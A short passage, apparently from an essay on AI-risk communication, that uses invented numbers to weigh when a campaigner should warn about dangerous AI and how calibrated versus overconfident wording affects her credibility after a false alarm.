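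Whether to risk a false alarm depends on how likely the danger is to come early. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that dangerous AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years and otherwise arrives later, and that a warning people trust has a 30% chance of averting disaster. A campaigner who protects her credibility by waiting five years to warn has a 24% chance of averting disaster (0.8 × 0.3). Warning now as well adds 6 percentage points (0.2 × 0.3), but a false alarm would weaken her later warning. Warning now is still the better choice if a false alarm would reduce the later warning's effect by less than a quarter.

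The threshold rises with the chance of early arrival. If that chance is 5%, warning now is the better choice only if it reduces her later influence by less than about 5%. If the chance is 50%, she does no worse by warning now even if nobody ever believes her again.

The result also depends on how confidently she words the early warning. In the earlier example, a listener who heard "20%" lost less than a tenth of their trust after a miss, while one who heard "95%" lost nine-tenths. If a warning's effect is proportional to trust, a campaigner who says 20% now and warns again later averts disaster about 28% of the time, which is better than waiting. If she says 95%, she does worse than if she had waited. Even if the exaggeration made her first warning certain to work, she would avert disaster only 22% of the time, because the danger has a four in five chance of coming later, when few people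 would still be listening to her.
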